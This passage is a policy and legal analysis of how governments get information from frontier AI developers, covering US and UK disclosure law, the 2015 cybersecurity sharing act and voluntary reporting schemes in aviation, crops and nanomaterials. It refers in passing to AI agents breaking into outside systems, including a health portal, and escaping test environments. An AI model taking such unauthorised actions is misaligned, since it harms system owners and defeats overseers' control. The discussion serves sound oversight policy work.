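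The facts of that case resemble an AI developer's situation. The nuclear industry's own safety body wrote reports on its members' plants, using candid comments from plant employees. It gave them to the commission voluntarily, on condition that the commission would not release them without its consent, according to Cowen's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A campaign group requested the reports and lost in court. Exemption 4 protects any commercial or financial information that someone provides voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) explains. The commission could have demanded the reports, but the court found nothing in the law that requires an agency to use its powers in the way that produces the most public records.

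After 1992, a company that volunteered information did not have to prove that disclosure would hurt it, while a company legally required to provide information still did. The Supreme Court removed most of this difference in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop earned from food stamps. The Court rejected the competitive harm test. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

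Under the Justice Department's October 2019 guidance on applying the ruling, agencies ask first whether the company keeps the information private, and then whether the government promised confidentiality, expressly or by implication, or indicated that it would publish. If the government did neither, the company's practice of keeping the information private is usually enough to make it confidential. Voluntary submissions therefore no longer get an easier test, but a company making one can still ask for a promise of confidentiality first and send nothing if it doesn't get one. A company that reports under a mandate can't withhold the information, and the mandate may itself require publication.

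Exemption 4 has gaps that matter for AI. The appeals court in Washington ruled in 2023 that information is not "commercial" just because its release might have commercial consequences. A model's architecture would easily qualify, but an account of an agent that broke into a hospital's computers might not if releasing it would cause only embarrassment. Since 2016 an agency has also had to foresee some harm from disclosure before it withholds a record. Another appeals court decided in 2022 that under Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which partly brings back the question of harm.

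Under a 1987 executive order, an agency that is considering releasing confidential business information generally has to notify the company first and give it a chance to object. The company can also sue to stop the release. A federal official who discloses trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI, which is part of a government department. Two exemptions matter most for companies:

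- Section 41 covers information that a public body received from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The exemption is absolute, but public interest is a defence to a claim for breach of confidence, so officials still have to consider it.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to damage someone's commercial interests. Officials may withhold it only if the public interest in doing so is stronger than the public interest in disclosure.

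The UK's Freedom of Information Act fully exempts any information that came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so the records of a test that UK AISI ran with GCHQ's help would be very hard to obtain.

None of these exemptions binds a legislature. The Australian government's emails about the Medicare breach became public because a senator asked for them.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

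Congress gave some cybersecurity information much stronger protection in 2015. The Act creates no duty to share. It protects a company that shares a "cyber threat indicator" (roughly, information needed to describe an attack or a security flaw) or a "defensive measure" against one. The company must share it for a cybersecurity purpose, and must first remove any personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat. The U.S. Code sets out what the company gets when it shares with the federal government:

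- Agencies must withhold the information from the public "without discretion", and state and local disclosure laws don't apply either.
- The company does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection by handing the information over.
- No government in the United States may use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules.
- Nobody can sue the company for having shared it.

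To be protected from lawsuits, a company normally has to send the information through the Department of Homeland Security's system, which accepts web forms, emails and automated feeds. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains that a company that goes straight to another agency generally keeps the other protections but loses this immunity, even if that agency immediately forwards the information to Homeland Security. This applies to a developer that reports a flaw only to CAISI, in the Commerce Department. The remedy is simple, because once a company has sent an indicator through the Homeland Security system, the immunity can extend to further indicators that it shares while discussing that threat with other agencies.

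However, that system automatically passes indicators to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. These agencies may use the information to investigate certain crimes, including offences under the main federal law against hacking. A developer that reported its own agent's break-in could therefore be giving evidence to prosecutors. The limit on regulatory use might not protect the developer either, because it covers lawful activities and a break-in may not be lawful.

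The immunity is also limited to the act of sharing information. If OpenAI told Homeland Security how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not sue over the report but could still sue over the break-in.

### Does the Act cover AI tests and incidents?

The definitions in the U.S. Code (2017) do not mention AI. They concern threats to information systems, whoever or whatever causes them. Applied to the kinds of information that developers hold, they probably give these results:

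| What the company shares | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that a model discovered during a test | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| How an agent broke into a real system, and what it took | Yes | The definition includes methods of attack and the harm an incident caused |
| Complete logs of the agent's activity | In part | The official guidance protects indicators extracted from logs, but bulk logs may fall outside the Act |
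| A score, such as 3 successes in 10 simulated attacks | Probably not | It measures a model's skill and does not describe a particular threat or flaw |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a weapon | Probably not | It defeats a control on what the model will say, not one that protects a computer system |
| Results of a biological weapons test | No | They involve no threat to a computer system |

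The score is the most debatable of these. The definition also includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", and a company could argue that a model's hacking ability is such an attribute. The argument is fairly weak while nobody is using the model in attacks, but it would be stronger if the company had caught criminals using it.

The Act therefore covers incident reports much better than reports on capabilities. It covers almost nothing about training plans or internal use, and its definitions exclude notices to foreign governments. For example, the Act would not have protected OpenAI's email to Services Australia about the Medicare portal, even though the email described an attack method in detail.

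### An Act that keeps expiring

In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which advised companies to prepare for another lapse. That extension ran out at the end of January. On 3 February President Trump signed a renewal that applied retroactively from the original expiry date and lasted until 30 September 2026 (Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding law then moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

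The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep this provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Defining AI would not by itself make a capability score a threat indicator. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that might include the defence bill, but negotiators had not yet released its text, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

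If the Act lapses, information that a company has already shared under it stays protected. Companies could still share new information, but without these protections, so their lawyers would probably tell some of them to wait. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that the government might then not know the extent of current cyber threats.

Another law, from 2022, protects incident reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, and does not expire with the 2015 Act. The U.S. Code exempts these reports, including voluntary ones, from freedom of information requests and limits how regulators can use them. It also keeps the reports, but not the underlying records, out of court proceedings. The 2022 law will require some companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the final rule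 was still under White House review in the autumn. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

### Asking ten companies the same question

Some rules restrict how the government asks for information, rather than what it does with the answers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies identical questions within 12 months. This applies even when answering is voluntary, because the law is meant to limit the time people spend on government forms, and a voluntary form takes as long to fill in as a compulsory one. The agency normally publishes its plan for 60 days of public comment, then sends it to the budget office and allows another 30 days of comment. The process usually takes months, though an agency can ask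 for emergency clearance.

A US agency may need clearance from the budget office to send a questionnaire to every frontier developer in the country, even though there are fewer than ten on most counts. Under the office's regulations, questions addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry are presumed to involve ten or more respondents. If frontier AI is an industry of six companies, a questionnaire to all six is presumed to need clearance. The agency could argue that the industry is AI development as a whole, and that six companies are a small part of its hundreds of firms. Michelle Donelan's request before the Bletchley summit went to about six companies. A US agency making the same request would have had to settle this question first, but Britain has no equivalent law.

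Under the Act, an agency does not need clearance to question a single company, invite public comments through a general notice or raise questions at a public meeting. Intelligence activities and Congress are also exempt. For an official in a hurry, the easiest option is to call each company separately and ask each one something slightly different, which is lawful but makes the answers hard to compare.

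### Asking a group for advice

An agency that invites several developers to the same meeting may come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This law applies when, to get a group's advice, the government sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders. The group needs a charter and a balanced membership. It generally must announce its meetings 15 days ahead and open them to the public, but it can close a session to discuss classified material or trade secrets.

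A meeting is not covered if participants only exchange facts or give their individual opinions. CAISSI could therefore ask five developers in one room how often their agents had escaped from test environments. The group would start to look like an advisory committee if CAISSI asked the five to agree on a recommended threshold for reporting escapes and kept calling the same people back. A single meeting is unlikely to qualify, because courts have tended to look for a fixed membership and an organised structure.

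President Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety. It would probably be covered if it included company executives and its job was to advise him, but a committee made up only of federal officials would not be.

### A test summary that three people want

Suppose a developer emails CAISI a four-page summary of a test in which its unreleased model completed most of a simulated cyberattack. The company marks the summary confidential but has no written agreement with the centre. A year later, after the model's release, three people want the document. One is a journalist, and another is a lawyer for a hospital suing the developer because criminals used the model to attack the hospital's network. The third works for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, which suspects that the company's public safety claims were false.

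The journalist would probably get very little. The Commerce Department would notify the company, the company would object, and Exemption 4 would probably apply. The company's case would be weaker if it had published similar scores for earlier models, since it could hardly claim that it customarily kept such scores private. The department must still release any parts it can reasonably separate from the confidential ones. If the summary described an unpatched software flaw, the 2015 Act would protect that part more firmly.

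The hospital's lawyer would probably get the summary from the company rather than the agency. Freedom of information exemptions limit only what an agency must give the public, so a judge could still order the company to hand the summary over in a lawsuit. The judge would probably restrict who could read it, which would keep it from competitors and the press. The company would have lost little by sharing the summary, because the hospital could have demanded the original test results anyway. But the company should leave its lawyers' analysis out of the summary, because most federal appeals courts hold that a company that gives a privileged document to the government gives up the privilege against everyone else.

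The FTC would probably get the summary too. Federal agencies can usually pass documents to one another, and the FTC can use its compulsory powers to demand the summary from the developer. The 2015 Act's limit on regulatory use would be unlikely to help, since a score is probably not a threat indicator. A state regulator would have more trouble getting the summary from CAISI but might also be able to demand it from the developer.

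A written agreement would help the company most against the journalist, because the Supreme Court relied on an express promise of confidentiality in Argus Leader. It could also limit who in government reads the summary and for what purpose, and require CAISI to warn the company before passing it on. The FTC might then have to approach the company directly, which would give the company a chance to contest or narrow the demand.

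The agreement should also cover results the government produces itself. Exemption 4 protects only information that an agency obtained from outside, so if CAISSI had run the same test, the score might not qualify. Federal laboratories can sign cooperative research and development agreements that let them keep certain results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. CAISSI's agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they include this protection.

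No agreement can override a court order or keep a record secret when no exemption covers it. If the agreement is only a memorandum of understanding and the government breaks a promise in it, the company's main remedy is to stop sharing information.

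## Do informal channels get governments more than mandates would?

Protecting volunteered information is worthwhile only if companies volunteer things that a law would not get from them. Supporters of informal channels claim six advantages: speed, flexibility, candour, depth, reach across borders and a two-way exchange. Nobody has tested these claims by asking AI companies the same questions with and without a penalty for not answering. The evidence comes instead from existing AI cases and from other industries, some of which have used voluntary reporting for decades.

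### Speed and flexibility

The best-supported advantage of informal channels is speed. Canada got specific facts about the Tumbler Ridge case within a week of asking OpenAI, and Britain got six companies' safety policies in about a month. A legislature is unlikely to pass a disclosure law that fast, and even a US agency that already has the power to require reports usually has to propose a rule and take comments on it first.

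Officials in other fields have long relied on quick, informal questions. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how regulators get information from the companies they regulate, describes an official writing a rule on motorcycle brakes who needed to know how temperature affects the friction between brake linings and discs. He phoned the trade association and asked. Stephen Breyer, who taught regulation at Harvard before he joined the Supreme Court, used to tell his students that the telephone was a regulator's most useful way to get information.

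Informal channels lose much of their speed advantage over mandates when the government wants more than a phone call can provide. A testing agreement can take months to negotiate, and a US government questionnaire to a whole industry may need clearance before it is sent.

The case for flexibility rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, though the argument is good. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules about frontier AI can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A law drafted in 2023 might have required certain test scores but left out agents that escape from their test environments, whereas a legislator can ask about such agents in the next letter to a developer.

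But this is an argument against detailed rules, and a mandate need not be detailed. Schuett and colleagues themselves recommend starting with mandatory high-level principles and close oversight of how companies apply them, then adding more specific rules. A duty to report "serious incidents" can cover a kind of incident that nobody had thought of when the law passed, though it would leave more room for dispute about what counts.

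### Why an industry keeps quiet

The argument for candour depends on why companies withhold information. Coglianese and colleagues treat this as a game between companies in the same industry. Suppose two companies both know that their product has a hazard, or that it could be made safer at low cost. If either tells the government, the government can regulate both. Their example below uses illustrative numbers, with company A's payoff first in each cell.

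| | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A reveals** | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

A does better by staying silent if it expects B to stay silent (10 against 8), and by talking if it expects B to talk (6 against 0). So silence can last, but only while each company trusts the other to stay silent. If A thinks B will stay silent with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from silence and 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from talking. Silence is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.75, so with these payoffs a one-in-three chance that B will talk is enough to make A talk first.

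Now suppose B would gain from regulation, perhaps because it has already solved the problem and its competitor hasn't. Coglianese and colleagues model this by raising B's payoff for talking alone from 8 to 11. B then does best by talking, whether or not A does, and if A expects this, it talks too.

This happened with aerosol cans in the 1970s. Manufacturers all opposed a ban on the propellants that damage the ozone layer until S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them. It had developed a water-based alternative twenty years earlier, so a ban would hurt it much less than its competitors. Its announcement showed officials that a ban was feasible.

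On this view, the regulator must find the company with the least to lose from talking or make talking more attractive. Private conversations help with both, because other companies punish those that talk. A former vice-president of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that his company "took a lot of hits" from the rest of the industry after it cooperated with regulators. Competitors sometimes tried to hold up its new construction.

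Coglianese and colleagues rate six tactics on how well they exploit differences between companies and how well they create new reasons to talk. Informal contact rates high on both. Voluntary questionnaires are good for finding willing companies but give the others no reason to answer, while mandates give companies a reason to answer but are poor for finding willing ones. Hearings and other formal proceedings are moderately good at exploiting differences and poor at creating reasons to talk. The ratings are based on reasoning and examples, so they are a useful guide to what to try but don't measure what each tactic yields.

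### Candour and depth

The best figure on how candid companies are with government comes from a mandate. American law requires chemical companies to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certain studies of toxic substances. In the 1990s, when fines ran up to $25,000 a day for each violation, the EPA offered to waive penalties for companies that handed over studies they had failed to submit, and companies handed over 11,000 of them.

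Relief from punishment led companies to submit thousands of studies that they had not reported despite a legal duty and heavy fines. Some companies said they had held studies back only because the rules were unclear, which may be true of many. But the amnesty appealed to companies only because the mandate had penalties to waive. The episode supports combining a mandate with leniency for companies that admit violations, but it is much weaker evidence that companies would have been candid without a mandate.

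Mandates can also produce false or incomplete answers. Eli Lilly left deaths among overseas patients out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex in the United States, where the drug reportedly caused about fifty deaths before the company withdrew it. But Lilly was prosecuted and pleaded guilty, and governments cannot threaten prosecution through informal channels.

Fairly good evidence suggests that governments learn in more depth when staff talk to staff. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to know whether tobacco companies manipulated the nicotine in cigarettes. Its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. Officials learned much more from current and former industry employees, whom they promised confidentiality. They also toured a Philip Morris factory, though the FDA had no power to inspect it. Nobody on the team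 had been inside a tobacco plant before. David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, later wrote that the agency had not known how to press the company because "we did not understand exactly what we were looking for".

An AI testing institute is often in the same position. CAISI's staff, for example, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent after learning how the system worked through early access. Philip Morris, though, probably cooperated because it feared regulation and hoped to soften it, so even this informal success was partly due to the threat of regulation.

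Voluntary requests can also reach a whole industry if the government makes them easy to answer. In 2000 the EPA surveyed about 1,800 water systems. It mailed the questionnaire to the larger ones and sent consultants to collect the data from 603 small ones. Ninety percent of the small systems took part, against 69 percent overall, which implies that under 60 percent of the larger ones responded. But water systems had little to hide. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA asked several dozen chemical plants to let it inspect their security, and only a few agreed.

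### Across borders and in both directions

A voluntary channel can reach a company that a government has no power over. OpenAI told an Australian agency about the Medicare breach even though Australia had no AI reporting law, and UK AISI tests models that American companies build in the United States. A mandate from a small country would be hard to enforce against a company with few staff or assets there.

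Informal requests are just as easy to refuse from abroad. Mark Zuckerberg declined to testify before the British and Canadian parliaments. Mandates can also reach foreign companies if the market is large, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European law wherever it builds its models. The claimed advantage of informal channels is therefore most convincing for middle-sized countries on good terms with the developers. Informal channels have not brought Chinese developers into American testing.

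There is also some evidence of two-way exchange. Government testers have told developers about flaws, and the developers have fixed them. Coglianese and colleagues quote an EPA official who brought companies in early because otherwise the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous". In return, companies get early news of the government's plans. One corporate vice-president said his Washington staff and the EPA's were almost "joined at the hip".

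That remark should worry anyone outside these private conversations, because regulators who depend on a company for information may start to see problems as the company sees them. Coglianese and colleagues take this danger seriously, but they argue that a company will supply information that favours industry through any channel, so private contact mostly adds information that is unfavourable to industry. This seems too optimistic where only a few officials understand the subject and all of them learned it from the same companies. Coglianese and colleagues do recommend checking each source against others, which would help.

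### Near misses and serious incidents

Voluntary channels may suit some kinds of information better than others. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserves formal reporting to a designated authority, usually under a legal duty, for incidents that meet a defined threshold of harm. It assigns near misses, odd behaviour and other early warnings to voluntary channels, because companies will share less of them if sharing brings a penalty or a lawsuit.

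The Forum represents the developers that would have to file the reports. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have an interest in a narrow definition of an incident. The Forum warns that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and it wants deadlines that allow time for thorough analysis. OpenAI gave a similar reason for waiting about four weeks to tell Australia of a breach it had already documented. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address this objection.

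The distinction is still sensible, and it matches practice in aviation, where airlines must notify accident investigators of a crash but pilots can report a near miss voluntarily. Stein and colleagues draw a related distinction between two purposes of incident reporting, learning and accountability. The government will learn less from a reporter who fears being held to account.

Deciding which incidents are serious is difficult. OpenAI's staff saw an intrusion into a government health portal as a technical matter. If the company makes that judgement alone, a serious incident can be reported only voluntarily, or not at all. The Forum accepts that definitions need concrete thresholds. A simple threshold for cyber incidents would be any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not the agent did any damage.

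The Forum's own sharing scheme has so far run among its members. In March 2025 they agreed to exchange information on flaws and jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures. At the time of that report, it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

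### A million pilots' mistakes, and another million

The most successful voluntary scheme is probably the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call on the approach to an airport near Washington. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake at the same place and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

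The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following May. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA could take away their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised this and asked the space agency NASA to run the programme as a third party. NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976.

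NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants about things that went wrong. Two experienced analysts read each report within five working days, and they may phone the reporter with questions. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, keeps no copy of it, and eventually destroys the original report. The FAA is not allowed to ask who filed a report. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

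The strip also serves as a receipt. If the FAA later finds out about the violation by other means, it can still record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

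The programme began with about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 8,841 a month, which brought the total to more than two million. NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts from these reports, about one for every 280. Many alerts deal with small, fixable hazards. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed the same holding pattern in different directions.

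These figures come from NASA and measure reports filed, not accidents prevented. American flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft. A rise in reports doesn't show that errors rose, because more people may have learned that filing protects them. NASA also can't make anyone fix a problem. Reading the reports costs money, and in an older interview with InvestigateWest, the programme's director said its funding had been flat since 1997 and staff fully processed only 20 percent of reports.

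Even so, many people use the scheme to report their own mistakes, and airports and the FAA have acted on those reports. The scheme operates in one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, and the immunity is valuable because the FAA can otherwise end a pilot's career.

### Genetically engineered crops

The FDA's scheme for genetically engineered crops shows that a voluntary process can get nearly every company to take part without immunity or secrecy. In 1992 the FDA decided to treat food from these crops much like other food. Companies would be legally responsible for the food's safety, and the FDA encouraged them to consult the agency before selling it.

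A company usually meets FDA scientists early in a new crop's development to agree on what to test. Later it sends a summary of its safety and nutritional data, comparing the crop with the conventional one. The scientists ask questions, and if the answers satisfy them, the FDA publishes a letter telling the company that it has no further questions at this time. The FDA does not approve the crop, and the safety conclusion remains the company's own.

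Few mandates achieve better participation than the FDA's voluntary consultations on genetically engineered foods. In 2001 the agency said it knew of no such food on the American market that had skipped the process, and it has since completed more than 150 consultations.

Companies had good reasons to consult the FDA. Grain traders, food manufacturers and foreign buyers might refuse a crop that the FDA had never looked at. The FDA could also remove unsafe food from sale, and it could require formal approval of a new substance in food unless experts generally recognised it as safe. Many developers already needed permission from the Agriculture Department to grow their crops, and from the EPA if the plants produced a pesticide, so consulting the FDA was a small extra step.

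But companies can take part without giving the regulator all the data it wants. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the scheme in 2002. The experts they consulted were broadly satisfied with the tests, but the auditors noted that the FDA relied on companies' summaries and recommended that it obtain the raw data from some companies at random. The next year the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, reviewed 14 of the submissions. It reported that the FDA had asked for more data in six cases and that the company had not supplied it in three of those. The group favoured mandatory approval, but its finding is what one would expect when the regulator cannot require companies to supply data.

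In 2001 the FDA thought the voluntary scheme might not last. It proposed requiring companies to notify it at least 120 days before selling a new engineered food, partly because future crops might be more complicated. It never finalised the rule.

### Nanomaterials

Manufacturers make engineered nanomaterials with extremely small structures, often to give them new properties. By the mid-2000s companies were putting them in products such as coatings and sunscreens, and governments knew little about who made which ones or whether they were toxic. The situation was quite similar to that of frontier AI, in that the technology was new, the companies had the data and regulators did not yet know what to require.

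Britain tried a voluntary scheme for nanomaterials first. From September 2006 the environment department asked companies to send whatever data they already had on each material. In two years it received only about a dozen submissions, a few of them from universities. In 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended that the government make reporting mandatory.

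The EPA began publicly discussing a voluntary American programme in 2005 and launched it in January 2008. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), it had a basic part, in which companies reported existing data on an optional form, and an in-depth part, in which they would help test selected materials. By 8 December that year, 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials and seven more had promised to, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes NMSP Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies joined the in-depth part, according to CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009).

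The EPA called this a success but admitted that it still lacked much of the health and safety information it had hoped for. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, was more critical in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), pointing out that the submissions covered less than 10 percent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that the EPA thought were probably in commercial production. That share is lower than 123 out of 1,000, perhaps because some of the 123 were not yet on the market.

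Companies could stay out of the programme without losing anything, but taking part carried a risk. The EPA found 18 materials in the submissions that might have needed a legal notice before manufacture, according to Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009). A company could therefore volunteer its data and learn that it might have broken the law, and the programme offered it no equivalent of the pilot's receipt.

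The EPA already had the power to require reports. *Out of Hibernation* (Shudtz 2009), written for an advocacy group, welcomed signs that the agency would consider using that power. But the EPA did not propose a reporting rule until 2015, and it issued the rule in January 2017. The rule required manufacturers and processors to report once on nanomaterials they had handled in the previous three years, and to notify the EPA before starting on most new ones. They had to give production volumes, uses, likely exposure and any health and safety data they held. Small companies were exempt, and the first reports were due in August 2018.

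The voluntary programme produced some data within a year of its launch, while the mandate took most of a decade. But that speed didn't help the government with most nanomaterials on the market. It is hard to know whether the programme delayed the rule or the EPA would have been just as slow without it. At the least, the programme let the agency appear to be acting while it knew little about most of the industry.

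### What separates the successes from the failures

Four conditions account for most of the difference between these schemes. The table shows how fully each condition was met in each scheme, and how fully it is met for frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| | Aviation | Engineered crops | Nanomaterials | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Yes, for most honest mistakes | No | No | Very limited |
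| Trusted recipient | NASA, which can't punish anyone | The FDA, which developers already knew | The regulators themselves | UK AISI, mostly; CAISSI, less clearly |
| Private reason to take part | Pilots keep their licences | Buyers want the FDA's letter | Almost none | Some, mainly expert testing |
| Credible threat | The FAA can suspend a licence | The FDA can remove unsafe food | Legal powers that the EPA was slow to use | Varies by country |
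| Participation | Over 100,000 reports in 2023 | Nearly every product | A small minority | Most leading Western developers, on their own terms |

A scheme doesn't need all four conditions. Crop developers wanted to sell their crops, so they consulted the FDA even without immunity. But the nanomaterials schemes, which met almost none of the conditions, did badly in both countries. A legal power does not help much if companies don't expect anyone to use it.

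Frontier AI reporting is weakest on immunity. In the United States, the 2015 cybersecurity law protects some incident reports but not the company's conduct in the incident. No government offers AI developers a general arrangement like the one for pilots, who can get relief from punishment by reporting promptly and honestly. American law would make such an arrangement hard to offer, because a promise from one federal agency would not prevent action by a state attorney general or a private lawsuit. A country with a single AI regulator could offer one more easily, and Australia could include one in the reporting duty it has announced.

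Who receives the information matters almost as much. NASA is a good recipient partly because it is independent. UK AISI resembles it in having technical staff and no power to fine anyone, though its department also courts AI companies. CAISI has become less like NASA as the White House has taken more control, and a developer may wonder whether a candid report will stay with the testers or reach a political adviser. CAISI's independence would therefore be worth protecting even if that made the centre less influential in Washington.

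Developers have some private incentive to take part, since they get free testing by people with security clearances and perhaps a better relationship with a large customer. But they get nothing as commercially useful as the FDA's letter, because neither government certifies models as safe.

The threat of regulation differs most between countries. The European Union already has binding duties, and Australia has said it will introduce some. In the United States, the executive order on voluntary testing carries no threat of licensing, though the export letter to Anthropic may frighten developers into cooperating. But an unpredictable threat gives companies little incentive to be candid, because they can't tell whether an honest report will protect them or prompt another letter.

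### Would a scheme for pilots work for six rivals?

One objection is that aviation is too different from AI for the comparison to hold. About 850,000 people could file a report under NASA's scheme, according to the agency's overview, which uses figures from 2008. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading Western developers, and they compete fiercely. If someone reports that an unreleased model with unusual skills broke out of a particular kind of test, everyone in the field may guess whose model it was, even with the name removed from the form.

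Having few incidents to study also limits what a government can learn. NASA can identify a confusing runway marking because many pilots report it. With a few dozen AI incidents a year, officials couldn't tell a pattern from a coincidence by counting. They would have to investigate each incident closely, which takes more cooperation from the company than filling out a two-page form takes from a pilot.

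The objection is partly wrong, because aviation reports come from individual pilots, even though a few airlines employ most American airline pilots. AI developers employ thousands of engineers, and a scheme could protect them individually even where the company's identity is obvious. Engineers would need protection mainly from their employer, not from a regulator. As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids nuclear companies to punish employees who report violations, and it bans settlement agreements that would stop an employee from talking to it.

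Aviation also has a self-reporting scheme for companies, which is a closer model for AI developers. An airline that discovers its own violation can usually avoid a fine by reporting it before the FAA finds out by other means and then fixing the problem. The scheme went wrong in March 2007, when Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several days with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. The Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised the FAA office for being too collaborative with the airline, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. If a regulator is lenient with companies that report their own violations, somebody outside that relationship needs to check that the problems have been fixed.

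Rivalry can even help a government. In the two-company game, each company had to be 75 percent sure that the other would stay silent. If six companies shared a secret that any of them could reveal, each would need to be about 94 percent sure of each of its five rivals, because 0.944<sup>5</sup> is roughly 0.75. This assumes that the payoffs stay the same and that the rivals decide independently. An industry-wide secret, such as a test that every developer knows is unreliable, should therefore be hard to keep if officials ask each company privately.

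That reasoning fails for secrets that only one company knows. Anthropic, for example, could not have told Australia about the Medicare breach, because it had no way of knowing about it.

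## Why would a company share what it need not, and what does it leave out?

A company may tell the government about a problem even when no competitor knows about it and could reveal it, because officials may draw conclusions from the company's silence. Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, made this argument in separate 1981 papers, mainly about sellers who know more than their customers. If a seller could easily prove that a product is good and doesn't, a sensible customer assumes that it is bad. The seller with the best product therefore offers proof. The seller with the next best product has to do the same, or customers will assume it is no better than the rest. This continues down to the seller with the worst product, who gains nothing by disclosing its quality.

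### Five developers and a suspicious government

In a hypothetical example, five developers have models with risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each developer knows its own number. A developer that proves its number to the government receives that much scrutiny. The government can't tell the silent developers apart, so it gives each of them scrutiny equal to their average risk. All five want as little scrutiny as possible.

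If disclosure costs nothing, the silent group shrinks in steps:

| Still silent | Scrutiny of each | Who does better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

Every developer except the riskiest discloses its risk, and the government can work out the遺remaining one by elimination, so it learns every developer's risk without passing a law.

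Disclosing may itself burden a developer, perhaps through lawyers' fees and lost secrets. If that burden equals 1.2 units of scrutiny, Developer 1 bears a total of 2.2 if it discloses and 3 if it stays silent with the others, so it discloses. The average for the remaining four rises to 3.5. Developer 2 would bear 3.2 by disclosing, so it discloses too, and the average rises to 4. Developer 3 would bear 4.2, so it stays silent along with 4 and 5. If the burden were above 2, nobody would disclose, and if it were below 0.5, the outcome would be the same as with no burden. A government can therefore learn more by reducing the burden of disclosure, for example with better legal protection, as well as by treating silence more harshly.

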